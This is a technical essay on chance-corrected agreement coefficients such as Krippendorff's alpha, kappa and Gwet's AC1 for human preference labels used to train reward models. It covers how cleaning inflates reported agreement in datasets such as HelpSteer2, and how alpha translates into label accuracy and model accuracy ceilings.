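Zhao, Liu and Deng (2013), in *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*, examined 22 coefficients and argued that each relies on questionable assumptions about how raters behave. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, restate the argument with an example in which two raters each draw a marble before labelling an item. If the colours match, the raters give the label that goes with that colour without judging the item. Otherwise, they judge it honestly. The usual correction formula fits raters who behave like this.

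For pi in the harm example, 6% of the marbles would stand for "harmful" and 94% for "harmless". The raters would draw matching marbles 88.7% of the time and read only the other 113 of the 1,000 responses. Most real raters instead try to answer properly and guess only when they can't tell, so chance agreement should depend on how difficult the items are, not how common each label is.

The argument is weaker if alpha only compares the real labels with what chance would produce, because that comparison doesn't assume that any rater guessed. Krippendorff describes zero as alpha's value when raters can't distinguish the items or assign labels drawn at random from the pool.

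Zhao and colleagues also tested seven coefficients on a task with known answers. More than 300 people in 53 cities judged the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers assembled 384 sessions from 9,950 pairs of judgements, each session with 100 items judged by two raters. They varied the number of possible answers (two, four, six or eight), the difference in length (one to eight pixels) and how evenly the right answers were spread (50–50, 75–25 or 99–1).

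The researchers designed the bars so that raters who guessed would choose between the two longest. Two guessing raters were therefore as likely to agree on the wrong bar as on the right one. The researchers doubled the share of wrong agreements to get true chance agreement, then subtracted this from raw agreement to get what they call true reliability. The table shows the results for raw agreement and three of the coefficients. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in true reliability that each measure accounts for.

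| | Average | Typical error | Squared correlation | At 50–50 | At 99–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reliability | 0.555 | | | 0.550 | 0.560 |
| Raw agreement | 0.685 | 0.130 | 0.84 | 0.688 | 0.690 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.600 | 0.093 | 0.72 | 0.592 | 0.619 |
| Bennett's S | 0.556 | 0.096 | 0.69 | 0.560 | 0.561 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.241 | 0.323 | 0.31 | 0.374 | 0.045 |

Pi and kappa performed almost exactly like alpha. All three estimated average chance agreement at about 57%, when the true figure was 13%, and their estimates tended to be higher in sessions where true chance agreement was lower. Uneven answers reduced alpha by almost nine-tenths but did not change true reliability.

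These are serious failures, but the test favoured raw agreement. True reliability was calculated as raw agreement minus a term that averaged only 13 points, so the two were bound to be closely related. True reliability is also on a different scale from the coefficients, which divide by 1 minus chance agreement. A coefficient that removed exactly the true 13% would have been about 0.555 / 0.87 = 0.64, not 0.555. The sessions also reused each judgement about four times on average, so they provide less independent evidence than 384 separate studies would.

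AC1's good results don't confirm the reasoning behind it. Feng and Zhao wrote in 2016 that AC1's estimate of chance agreement rises strongly with difficulty, but in the bar experiment, difficulty explained less than 1% of the variation in that estimate. Zhao and colleagues attribute AC1's accuracy mainly to errors that happened to offset each other.

They suggest subtracting about 15 points from raw agreement as a rough estimate of reliability. This would work badly for hard comparisons. In the hardest sessions, raw agreement was 52% and true reliability was only 14%, so subtracting 15 points would give an estimate of 37%. Alpha averaged 0.02 in these sessions, much closer to the true value than raw agreement, S or AC1. Many preference pairs are hard in this sense, especially when both responses come from the same model.

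### Krippendorff's reply

In his reply to the 2013 paper, which Gwet quotes, Krippendorff discussed two doctors who test the same 1,000 people for a rare disease. Each doctor finds one case, but in different people. They agree on the other 998 people, and alpha is just below zero, while AC1 would be 0.998. Krippendorff called the test "totally unreliable" because the doctors never agreed that anyone had the disease.

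Gwet finds this outrageous. He argues that raters who agree on 998 of 1,000 cases agree strongly in any ordinary sense, and that a coefficient of agreement should show it. Whether a test can detect a rare disease is a separate question that needs a different study and other statistics, such as the odds ratio. He also reverses the example, making the disease so common that each doctor finds only one healthy person, again not the same one. The doctors have now correctly identified 998 patients, but alpha is still about zero.

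The reversed example is less damaging than it seems. Doctors who declared everyone ill without an examination would have identified the same 998 patients. We can't tell from the labels alone whether the doctors can distinguish sick people from healthy ones, because the labels hardly vary.

The same problem affects AC1 in the harm example. If both raters flagged 6% of the responses at random, they would agree on 88.7% of them. Alpha would be 0, but AC1 would be 0.87, almost as high as the 0.89 for the real labels. A high AC1 for a rare label is therefore weak evidence that the raters read the responses.

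According to Feng and Zhao, Krippendorff proposed checking that the labels vary enough before computing alpha. They reply that data can pass this check and still show high agreement with a low alpha. Low variation also makes alpha less precise. With 1,000 responses, alpha's margin of error in the harm example is about ±0.09, but it would be about ±0.04 if half the labels were flags.

The dispute is partly about what "reliability" means. Feng and Zhao complain that Krippendorff once used the word for agreement among raters and later redefined it as the ability to rely on data. Zhao, Feng and colleagues argue in *We Agreed to Measure Agreement* (2018) that the new definition removes the justification for alpha.

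The two meanings lead to different results when a label is rare. Suppose that raters judge 82% of responses correctly, whether these are harmful or harmless, and make their errors independently:

| | Half the responses are harmful | 1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 70% | 70% |
| Flags that are correct | 82% | 4% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.41 | 0.58 |

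The raters are equally skilled in both cases, so Zhao and colleagues reasonably argue that a measure of skill should not fall as sharply as alpha does. But when only 1% of responses are harmful, false alarms far outnumber correct flags, so a classifier trained on single flags would learn mostly from mistakes. The low alpha reflects this, whereas AC1 rises. When labels are uneven, alpha is a poor measure of raters' skill but a better guide than AC1 to whether their individual labels are usable.

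### Preference choices, ties and rare flags

When raters choose between two responses whose names are assigned at random, each name gets about half the labels, so the choice of coefficient hardly matters. For example, if two raters agree on 73% of pairs and one name gets 55% of the labels, alpha is 0.45, S is 0.46 and AC1 is 0.47.

The coefficients diverge when each label names the system that wrote the preferred response and one system usually wins. If one system gets 80% of the labels, the same 73% agreement gives an alpha of 0.16, as calculated earlier, but an AC1 of 0.60.

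Meta's 2023 Llama 2 paper is an early example of preference work that uses Gwet's coefficient. Three people judged each comparison between two models' answers, on a seven-point scale for helpfulness. Meta chose Gwet's statistic because the company had found it to be the most stable across different kinds of measurement. AC2, a version of AC1 that gives partial credit when ratings are close, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 depending on which models were compared, and was lower for closely matched models. Raters may really have agreed less on these, since similar answers are harder to compare. But if the labels recorded which model was preferred, a clear winner would also have raised AC2 by making the labels less evenly distributed.

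Ties cause a different problem, because S and AC1 depend on the number of options available. If a team adds a tie button that nobody uses, and raters still agree on 73% of pairs, alpha stays at 0.46. But S rises from 0.46 to 0.60, because its chance agreement falls from a half to a third, and AC1 rises to 0.64. Artstein and Poesio trace this objection to S back to Scott's 1955 paper. The bar experiment confirmed the objection, since going from two options to eight raised S from 0.40 to 0.64 and AC1 from 0.47 to 0.66, although true reliability rose only from 0.54 to 0.58.

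When raters use the tie option regularly, the differences between the coefficients are modest. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, where 18% of labels were ties and the raters agreed on 66% of pairs, nominal alpha was 0.46, while S would be 0.49 and AC1 would be 0.50.

The largest differences occur with rare answers to yes-or-no criteria. In their September 2026 study of search results, Schmidt and colleagues asked raters whether a document fully resolved the query, with nothing important left to add. Only 11.8% of the yes-or-no answers were yes. Fleiss's kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846, and both figures imply raw agreement of about 88%. By the formula for pi, another rater confirmed a yes only about 48% of the time, though this is well above the 11.8% expected if the answers had been unrelated.

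Schmidt and colleagues also used each rater's grades to infer which of two lists of search results the rater preferred. Raters agreed on 72.1% of these preferences, and kappa was 0.421. The completeness question was much more reliable than these preferences by raw agreement, but about equally reliable by kappa. Kappa is the better guide for a team that wants to use the rare yes answers, because most of the 88% agreement on completeness consists of matching noes.

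### Choosing a coefficient

*Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024) recommends choosing two or more coefficients whose faults do the least harm in the situation at hand. It also reports that some researchers have begun to publish raw agreement alone, citing the bar experiment. *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?* (Quarfoot and Levine, 2016) favours AC2 and the Brennan-Prediger coefficient, which extends S to more than two raters, because both are more stable when items are unevenly spread over the labels. Stability helps when comparing raters' skill across datasets, but it doesn't prevent random flags from getting a high AC1 too.

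For preference labels and the checks that accompany them, this suggests the following rule:

- For binary choices, name the responses at random and report alpha. A second coefficient adds almost nothing.
- For ties or strengths of preference, report alpha with a distance function chosen in advance. Avoid S and AC1 if raters rarely use some of the options.
- For rare flags and yes-or-no criteria, report alpha together with the confirmation rate for the rare label. AC1 can appear beside them but should not replace them.
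- Use Cohen's kappa only when two fixed raters do all the labelling and the question is how well those two agree.

If a team wants to know whether its raters can recognise harmful responses, it can give them a separate test in which about half the responses are harmful. Labels from this test vary enough to estimate alpha fairly precisely. This alpha describes the raters' skill, and the team should not quote it for a dataset where harmful responses are rare, because the same raters can score 0.41 on the test and 0.03 on the dataset.

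A team should report raw agreement and the label shares alongside whichever coefficient it chooses. Zhao and colleagues warn that fixed thresholds for alpha favour evenly split labels, and readers can allow for this only if they know the shares. When there are two labels and every item has the same number of raters, readers can also calculate S, pi, AC1 and the confirmation rate from these two figures alone. For Cohen's kappa, they also need each rater's own label shares.

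## What published preference datasets report, and how cleaning raises the figure

Early preference datasets reported the share of comparisons on which two people chose the same response. Later ones usually report a chance-corrected coefficient, and some calculate it only after removing the labels that disagreed most. Removing those labels can make the same workforce's agreement look excellent instead of mediocre.

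### Early figures

In OpenAI's summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues found that contractors agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons in the training data and with the researchers on about 73%. These rates exclude comparisons on which either person was indifferent. The team also required new contractors to reach a minimum agreement with the researchers before starting, and dismissed the weakest performers during the project.

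InstructGPT's two agreement rates, 72.6% and 77.3%, were similar. The higher rate came from the separate group of contractors, who hadn't taken the screening test, so these figures don't show that screening improves agreement. The two groups may have compared different responses, which could explain the gap.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports a lower figure, 63%, for Anthropic's early data on helpfulness and harmlessness, and calls it poor. The figure measures how often crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers, not with each other. About 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the data, and the team judged them by the sophistication of their conversations with the model rather than by how often their labels matched anyone else's.

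Each item in that dataset has only one label, so later researchers had to relabel some items to learn more about the labels' reliability. De Langis and colleagues relabeled 1,000 of the helpfulness pairs, and the new choices matched the original labels 59% of the time. The new raters agreed with each other on 62% or 63% of pairs. Three comparisons between different groups of people all gave about 60% agreement, which suggests that the pairs and the instructions contributed more to the low agreement than the original workers did.

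Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and safety separately, and agreement was 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. When they asked for one overall preference instead, agreement was 61.7%. To give an overall preference, each rater has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety, and raters may decide differently.

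### The datasets side by side

Newer releases usually have several labels per item. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed MultiPref in *Diverging Preferences*. Its raters chose a response or a tie and marked each preference as slight or significant. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected scores from 1 to 5 in *HelpSteer2*, and two later NVIDIA datasets added choices between responses, with a strength for each. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) relabelled another part of Anthropic's data in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) describes a comparison of generated images. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduces Arena Webdev Preferences, a set of votes by Arena's users on pairs of websites.

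In the table, "≈" marks an alpha calculated as twice the raw agreement minus one. Weighted kappa is Cohen's kappa with each disagreement weighted by the squared distance between the grades.

| Dataset | Year | Raters | Labels per item | Raw agreement | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | 2020 | Contractors | Mostly 1 | 72% | ≈ 0.44 |
| InstructGPT, training raters | 2022 | About 40 contractors | – | 72.6% | ≈ 0.45 |
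| InstructGPT, other raters | 2022 | Contractors | – | 77.3% | ≈ 0.55 |
| Anthropic helpful-harmless | 2022 | Crowdworkers | 1 | 63%, with researchers | ≈ 0.26 |
| Safe RLHF, helpfulness | 2023 | Crowdworkers | – | 69.0% | ≈ 0.38 |
| Safe RLHF, overall preference | 2023 | Crowdworkers | – | 61.7% | ≈ 0.23 |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness scores | 2024 | About 1,000 | 3–5 | – | Weighted kappa 0.465; cleaned, 0.791 |
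| HelpSteer2-Preference | 2024 | Scale AI raters | 3–5 | – | Weighted kappa 0.489; cleaned, 0.878 |
| MultiPref | 2024 | 189 crowdworkers | 4 | – | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| Reading-process study | 2025 | 300 crowdworkers | 3 | – | Alpha 0.25 |
| Anthropic data, relabelled by students | 2025 | 33 students | 2 | 59%, ties allowed | Weighted kappa 0.43 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | Over 6,400 | 3–5 | – | Cleaned, weighted kappa 0.890 |
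| Research reports | 2026 | 16 experts | 3 | 71.4% | Fleiss's kappa 0.428 |
| Generated images | 2026 | 3 | 3 | 83.8%, ties left out | Fleiss's kappa 0.49 |
| Arena Webdev Preferences | 2026 | Arena users | 1 | – | Not computable |

The three coefficients from heavily cleaned data lie between 0.79 and 0.89, and the others are all 0.55 or lower.

Coefficients with different names can give similar values. NVIDIA's team used Cohen's kappa because few of its 1,000 raters had many samples in common, although that is a reason to use alpha. But if the two columns of labels contain different raters in no particular order, each label makes up nearly the same share of both columns, so weighted kappa is close to alpha with the interval distance.

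How a project handles ties and identifies the responses matters more. In the image study, 83.8% agreement would correspond to an alpha of about 0.68, but the reported kappa is 0.49. The 83.8% covers only pairs on which both people chose an image, while the kappa includes ties as a third label. The labels also recorded which model won, and all three people favoured the same model in every set of prompts, so the kappa treats part of their agreement as chance.

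### How agreement depends on the pairs

In the summarisation project, agreement between contractors and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient contractors on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient contractors on the easiest comparisons.

The researchers' agreement with one another better shows the effect of difficulty alone. Within the same small group, agreement rose from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, which corresponds to an increase in alpha from 0.30 to 0.60. After discussion, agreement reached 95%, which corresponds to an alpha of 0.90.

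Agreement also varies by subject. In the research-report dataset, kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. Because the raters had only two options, these figures imply that two experts agreed on about 75% of the legal reports and 67% of the arts reports.

The 16 experts in this study all had at least a master's degree. Before starting, they had to match the researchers' verdicts on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs, and the guidelines encouraged them to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair. Their 71.4% agreement is slightly below that of InstructGPT's contractors, but expertise and time may still have made a difference, because the experts had no easy pairs to raise their average. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* explains that the team kept only the two best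 reports for each query, since a strong report beside an obviously weak one would teach a model little.

Arena Webdev Preferences, by contrast, excludes ties, pairs of websites whose code differed by less than 5% of its characters, and comparisons where users spent less than one minute or more than ten with the websites. If someone collected second labels for the remaining 6,858 comparisons, agreement would probably be higher than for all the comparisons users saw. A coefficient from one dataset is therefore a poor benchmark for the raters of another, unless the pairs are similarly hard.

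### The HelpSteer2 case

HelpSteer2 is unusually well documented, so readers can trace how its coefficient changed during cleaning. Raters in the United States, hired through Scale AI, scored each response on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other, which was meant to keep their scores consistent.

Three people scored each sample at first. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, the vendor added two more raters. The average was 3.41 raters per sample, so about a fifth of the samples needed the extra two.

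Weighted kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 in the initial collection. Working with the vendor, Wang and colleagues then clarified the guidelines, for instance on how to judge helpfulness when a prompt is unclear, and kept only the three annotations that agreed most out of up to five. The vendor had at least two people review every annotation and removed the work of raters whom it distrusted or who consistently disagreed with others. After these changes, kappa rose to 0.706.

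Finally, the team dropped samples in which the remaining helpfulness scores for either response differed by more than 2 points. This removed about 10% of the samples and brought kappa to 0.791. In total, the vendor and the team excluded about half of all annotations.

| Quality | Initial | After changes and checks | After final filter | Gain from final filter | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
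| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 0.085 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.078 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.041 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.011 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.012 | 0.06 |

The last two columns show the effect of the final filter, which was based only on helpfulness. Agreement on the other qualities rose roughly in proportion to their correlation with helpfulness. Agreement on verbosity barely changed, though it should have improved too if the filter had mainly removed careless work. The filter seems mostly to have removed disagreements about helpfulness itself, some of which may have been reasonable differences of opinion.

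The earlier changes raised all five coefficients by at least 0.12, as one would expect from clearer guidelines and more careful raters, so part of the rise to 0.706 was probably a real improvement. Keeping the closest three annotations also contributed, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* shows the effect of selection alone, because it reports agreement on the same set of choices before and after filtering, with no new judgements added. Raters chose between two responses on a scale from −3 to 3 without zero, and weighted kappa for the raw choices was 0.489. The team kept the three closest choices for each pair, then dropped the 10% of pairs in which those three spanned more than 2 points. For example, if four raters chose −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points, so the pair was dropped. Kappa for the remaining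 choices was 0.843.

The team then averaged the three choices for each remaining pair and rounded the result, which gave zero for 22% of the pairs. They dropped these too, and kappa reached 0.878. The scale has no zero, so an average this close to zero means that the raters had chosen different responses. The earlier 0.843, which the team calls strong, therefore comes from data in which raters disagreed about the better response in more than a fifth of the pairs. Weighted kappa treats −1 and 1 as a small disagreement, even though they stand for preferences for different responses.

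The last step also removed every pair on which the kept raters preferred different responses. Their choices spanned no more than 2 points, so they could only be on opposite sides if they were −1 and 1. Any mixture of three of these averages to −1/3 or 1/3, which rounds to zero. In each remaining pair, all the kept raters preferred the same response. If a team reduced these labels to A or B, alpha would be 1 because of the cleaning rules, however reliable the raters were.

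Zhang and colleagues restored all the annotations that HelpSteer2 had excluded. They then subtracted one response's helpfulness score from the other's, treating a difference of 1 as a slight preference and a larger one as a significant preference. Weighted kappa for these derived preferences was 0.389, which is most comparable to the raw 0.489 for direct choices. The 0.791 describes scores for single responses, so the gap between it and 0.389 doesn't measure the effect of cleaning.

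Zhang and colleagues also found that raters preferred different responses on 24% of pairs in the restored HelpSteer2 data and 39% in MultiPref, not counting disagreements where no rater had more than a slight preference. Whether removing such pairs is justified depends partly on why the raters disagreed.

### How selection creates agreement

Suppose five raters each toss a coin to choose between A and B. At least three of them will always make the same choice, so if the team keeps the three closest labels for every pair, observed agreement is 100% and alpha is 1. The kept labels still have nothing to do with the responses, because the majority of five coin tosses is equally likely to be A or B.

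Dropping items with wide disagreements has a milder effect of the same kind. Suppose two raters give random scores from 1 to 5. In six of the 25 equally likely combinations, the scores are 3 or 4 points apart. Dropping those six raises weighted kappa from 0 to 0.50. With three raters, dropping every item whose scores span more than 2 points also gives 0.50, but the team would have to discard 48% of its items.

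The HelpSteer2 raters were not choosing at random, and the final filter removed far fewer samples, so it probably inflated the coefficient less. But the example shows why a high coefficient after cleaning is weak evidence about raters, because it measures how closely the remaining labels agree, which the team decided in advance.

Cleaned labels may still be better than raw ones, since a label based on several people's judgments is more reliable than one person's. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of averaged ratings and doesn't depend on selecting labels that agree. A raw coefficient of 0.489 for one rater implies about 0.74 for the average of three raters chosen at random. This figure is more credible for averaged preferences than 0.489, which describes one rater's label, or 0.878, which describes labels chosen because they agree.

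HelpSteer3-Preference followed the same procedure. Weighted kappa was 0.890 overall, 0.894 to 0.897 for general, scientific and coding prompts, and 0.857 for multilingual ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this agreement to strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outliers and disputed samples, but we can't tell how much each contributed because kappa was calculated after all of them. The multilingual raters chose "slightly better" more often, so their labels were less spread out, which lowers kappa even if the raters were no worse.

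Some teams use agreement to decide when to stop cleaning their data. For the 64,390 pairs of videos in *Reward Lightning* (2026), five professional annotators scored each video. The team discarded pairs that failed its criteria and repeated the process until agreement stabilised. Agreement used this way is no longer an independent check on the result.

The same project also hid check items among the real ones (5% of the total) and removed the data of anyone who failed them. If the check items have clear answers, this is a safer way to clean the data than excluding raters who disagree with their colleagues, which also removes attentive people with unusual tastes. In the research-report project, experts who got fewer than 80% of such items right had to pause for retraining.

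A team that cleans its labels should first report the coefficient for all of them, then the share removed at each step. To test the cleaning, it can set aside one randomly chosen label per pair beforehand, clean the rest, and count how often the label it set aside matches the final verdict. If the labels were coin tosses, they would match about 50% of the time, even if the cleaned labels agreed perfectly. This test does not show whether cleaning produces a better reward model.

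### Choices compared with single ratings

Dsouza and Kovatchev tested whether people choose between two responses more reliably than they rate one at a time, as developers often assume. They used 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. The 33 raters were students on a graduate computer science course who had an hour of training. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. Two students labelled each item. They rated each response from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose the better response and said how much better it was.

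Agreement was similar, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the choices. The comparison slightly favours ratings, because agreement that some prompts got better responses than others also raises their kappa. When Dsouza and Kovatchev converted the ratings into preferences and ignored strength, kappa was 0.38 for the converted ratings and 0.40 for the direct choices. The two students gave the same verdict on 54% of pairs using converted ratings and 59% using direct choices.

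*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, instead found that people agreed more closely with the group when they chose between items than when they rated them singly. Each person's ranking of the items correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 for choices and 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. People used the rating scale very differently, with average scores from 2.30 to 3.65, and one person gave the highest or lowest score 10% of the time while another did so 81% of the time. But a ranking based on choices combines several comparisons per item, so averaging may explain part of the advantage. People also differed in how they made choices, since some never declared a tie and others did so for up to a quarter of the pairs.

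Dsouza and Kovatchev also cleaned their data by dropping items on which the two students were 3 or more points apart. This removed about 10% of the ratings and about 13% of the choices, and weighted kappa rose to 0.70 for ratings and 0.72 for choices. They described the remaining data as high-quality.

Each student in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study judged the same pairs in both formats, so we can check whether the dropped items were inherently ambiguous, a check most datasets don't allow. If they were, the same items should have been ambiguous in both formats, but only about a quarter of the items ambiguous in one format were also ambiguous in the other. Cleaning also did little for the students' consistency with themselves. For the direction of preference, it raised kappa between students from 0.40 to 0.64 on the choices, but kappa between students' choices and their own ratings rose only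 from 0.50 to 0.56, even after items ambiguous in either format were dropped.

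## What the coefficient implies for the reward model

Estimating how many preference labels are wrong, and how those errors affect a reward model, is more useful than comparing an alpha or an ICC with a published cut-off. The cut-offs are quick to apply, but they come from content analysis and medicine, where people use data differently.

### Where the cut-offs come from

The best-known rule for interpreting alpha is that data are fit for use at 0.8 or above, tolerable from 0.667 to 0.8, and suspect below that. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces the 0.8 to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook. Content analysts often test whether two hand-coded variables are correlated, and Krippendorff observed that such correlations tend to be insignificant when reliability is below 0.8. *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (Carletta, 1996) urged dialogue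 researchers to adopt content analysts' chance-corrected statistics, and the rule came with them. Reidsma and Carletta later called the rule irrelevant to machine learning, because disagreement affects a classifier differently from a correlation.

Landis and Koch introduced their verbal scale for kappa in 1977 while analysing how two neurologists diagnosed the same patients for multiple sclerosis, and they admitted that its divisions were arbitrary. Koo and Li wrote their guide to the ICC for chiropractors and other clinicians, who may treat a patient based on a single measurement. They also say that no standard values exist, and they ask readers to apply their reliability bands to the confidence interval instead of the estimate.

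For binary labels, alpha nearly equals the one-way ICC, so all three scales can apply to the same number:

| Coefficient | Krippendorff's rule | Landis and Koch | Koo and Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Suspect | Moderate | Poor |
| 0.70 | Tolerable | Substantial | Moderate |
| 0.85 | Fit for use | Almost perfect | Good |

None of the three was designed for a reward model, which learns from thousands of labels and doesn't depend on any one of them. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* points out that what counts as good agreement depends on the purpose of the assessment.

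Aiming for a cut-off can also make labels less useful. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who classified television programmes by how violent they were and concentrated on getting high agreement. The raters agreed, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

### From alpha to label accuracy

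Suppose that one response in every pair is better, and that each label picks it with the same probability q, independently of other labels. This q is the label accuracy. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

observed agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If a coin toss decides which response is called A, alpha is twice the observed agreement minus one:

alpha = 2q² + 2(1 − q)² − 1 = (2q − 1)²

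Solving for q gives:

q = (1 + √alpha) / 2

| Alpha | Observed agreement | Label accuracy | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 63% | 76% | 1 in 4 |
| 0.45 | 72.5% | 84% | 1 in 6 |
| 0.667 | 83% | 91% | 1 in 11 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 95% | 1 in 19 |

Under this model, an alpha of 0.45, about the level for InstructGPT's training labels, means that five out of six labels are correct, not that more than half are useless. Agreement is lower than accuracy because a mistake by either rater can make the two disagree.

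The formula assumes that raters are right more often than wrong, because alpha would also be 0.45 if they picked the worse response 84% of the time. Accuracy is lower than the table shows if raters share errors or if some pairs are harder than others. Differences in difficulty also affect how well a model can predict people's choices.

### Is human agreement the ceiling for a model?

Researchers often treat agreement between people as the highest accuracy a model can reach. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, two experts comparing pairs of research reports agreed 71.4% of the time, and the paper calls this a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels. Its system, which writes scoring criteria for each query and uses them to choose between the two reports, reached 65.7%. The paper concludes that the remaining errors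 come mostly from ambiguous pairs, not from limits of the model.

But a person who predicts another person's choice is a noisy predictor of a noisy target. A model can learn from thousands of labels which response people usually prefer, so its predictions need not be as noisy as one person's. To find the true ceiling, suppose that a share m of raters would choose the more popular response in a certain pair. The best possible model always names that response and is right with probability m. Let d be that response's lead, its share of the choices minus the other response's share, so d = 2m − 1. The steps are:

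1. On this pair, the best model's accuracy is (1 + d)/2, and two raters agree with probability m² + (1 − m)² = (1 + d²)/2.
2. Over all pairs, the best model's accuracy is (1 + the mean of d)/2. With names assigned by coin toss, alpha is the mean of d².
3. Because d lies between 0 and 1, d² is never larger than d. The mean of d is therefore at least alpha, and the best accuracy is at least (1 + alpha)/2, which is the agreement rate.
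4. The mean of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of their mean. The mean of d is therefore at most √alpha, and the best accuracy is at most (1 + √alpha)/2.

For the research reports, 71.4% agreement gives an alpha of 0.428, whose square root is 0.654. The ceiling on accuracy in predicting one fresh label therefore lies between the agreement rate of 71.4% and 82.7%.

The ceiling is 71.4% if experts are unanimous on 42.8% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, because no model can predict an evenly split label better than chance. It is 82.7% if experts split 82.7% to 17.3% on every pair. Real data lie between these extremes. If the more popular response is always the better one, the same range applies to label accuracy, so the accuracies in the previous table are upper limits when difficulty varies between pairs.

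The system's 65.7% measures how often it predicted the majority verdict of three experts, rather than a single fresh label. A majority is more predictable than one person, and the same reasoning puts the ceiling for predicting it between 71.4% and 92.1%. The system has covered about three-quarters of the distance from guessing to the ceiling if the ceiling is 71.4%, but just over a third if it is 92.1%, in which case a better model could still gain 26 points.

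The three experts in the study were also unanimous on 57.8% of the pairs, but this doesn't narrow the range, because with two options and three labels per pair, the agreement rate already determines the share of unanimous verdicts (about 57% here). A team needs at least four labels on some pairs to distinguish a dataset of clear cases and toss-ups from one in which raters occasionally make mistakes on any pair.

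### What majority voting adds

The majority of three labels is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

accuracy of the majority = q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

This raises accuracy from 76% to 85% when alpha is 0.26, and from 84% to 93% when alpha is 0.45.

Stiennon and colleagues tested majority voting in the summarisation project. Their contractors agreed with each other 72% of the time, which implies a label accuracy of 83% if errors are equally likely on every pair. The majority of three would then be right 92% of the time. Single contractors also matched researchers 72% of the time, so on the same assumption the researchers were 83% accurate too. The majority should therefore match a researcher on about 78% of comparisons (0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17), and the observed figure was 77%.

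If the comparisons had been a mix of clear cases and toss-ups, voting would have left agreement at 72%, because the majority of three random labels is still random. The observed 77% is much closer to what occasional mistakes on most pairs would produce. The researcher's choice also serves as the fourth label needed to narrow the range for the ceiling on accuracy in predicting one fresh label. If researchers and contractors lean the same way on each pair, 77% puts that ceiling between about 80% and 83%, well above the 72% agreement. The estimate is sensitive, though, since 76% would lower the bottom of the range to 78%. It also covers only the comparisons with enough shared labels, which may not represent the rest.

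If a project trains on majority verdicts, the alpha of a single label understates the reliability of its data. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, note that many language technology projects use combined labels but report only the reliability of individual ones. They propose also reporting k-rater reliability, the reliability of the combination of k labels. They offer several ways to calculate it, which they found gave very similar results.

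The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of averaged labels, so an alpha of 0.45 for one label becomes 0.71 for the share of three raters who chose A. The formula doesn't apply to majority verdicts, which discard the difference between a 3–0 and a 2–1 vote. The alpha between the verdicts of two separate panels could be from 0.45, the same as for single labels, to 0.73, depending on how difficulty varies across pairs. It can be measured directly by giving a sample of pairs to two panels of three and comparing their verdicts.

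A team with three labels for each comparison can train the reward model on the share of votes instead of the majority label, so that a 2–1 split pushes the two rewards less far apart than a unanimous vote does.

### More pairs or more labels per pair

A budget of 3,000 labels can pay for one label on each of 3,000 pairs or for three on each of 1,000. Suppose a reward model has to learn whether people prefer answers that cite a source, and that in pairs where only one answer does so, it is the better one 60% of the time. Perfect labels would show a 10-point advantage over an even split. Labelling errors shrink this advantage by a factor of 2q − 1, and a smaller number of pairs makes it harder to see. With an alpha of 0.45, the two designs compare as follows:

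| Design | Accuracy of training labels | Visible advantage | Standard error | Advantage divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 pairs, one label each | 84% | 6.7 points | 0.9 points | 7.3 |
| 1,000 pairs, majority of three | 93% | 8.6 points | 1.6 points | 5.4 |

In this model, single labels are less accurate than majority votes but give clearer evidence about what people prefer, whatever the label accuracy. Voting among three labels multiplies the visible advantage by at most 1.5, but it leaves a third as many pairs, which multiplies the standard error by 1.7. This supports Stiennon and colleagues' usual practice of collecting one label per comparison.

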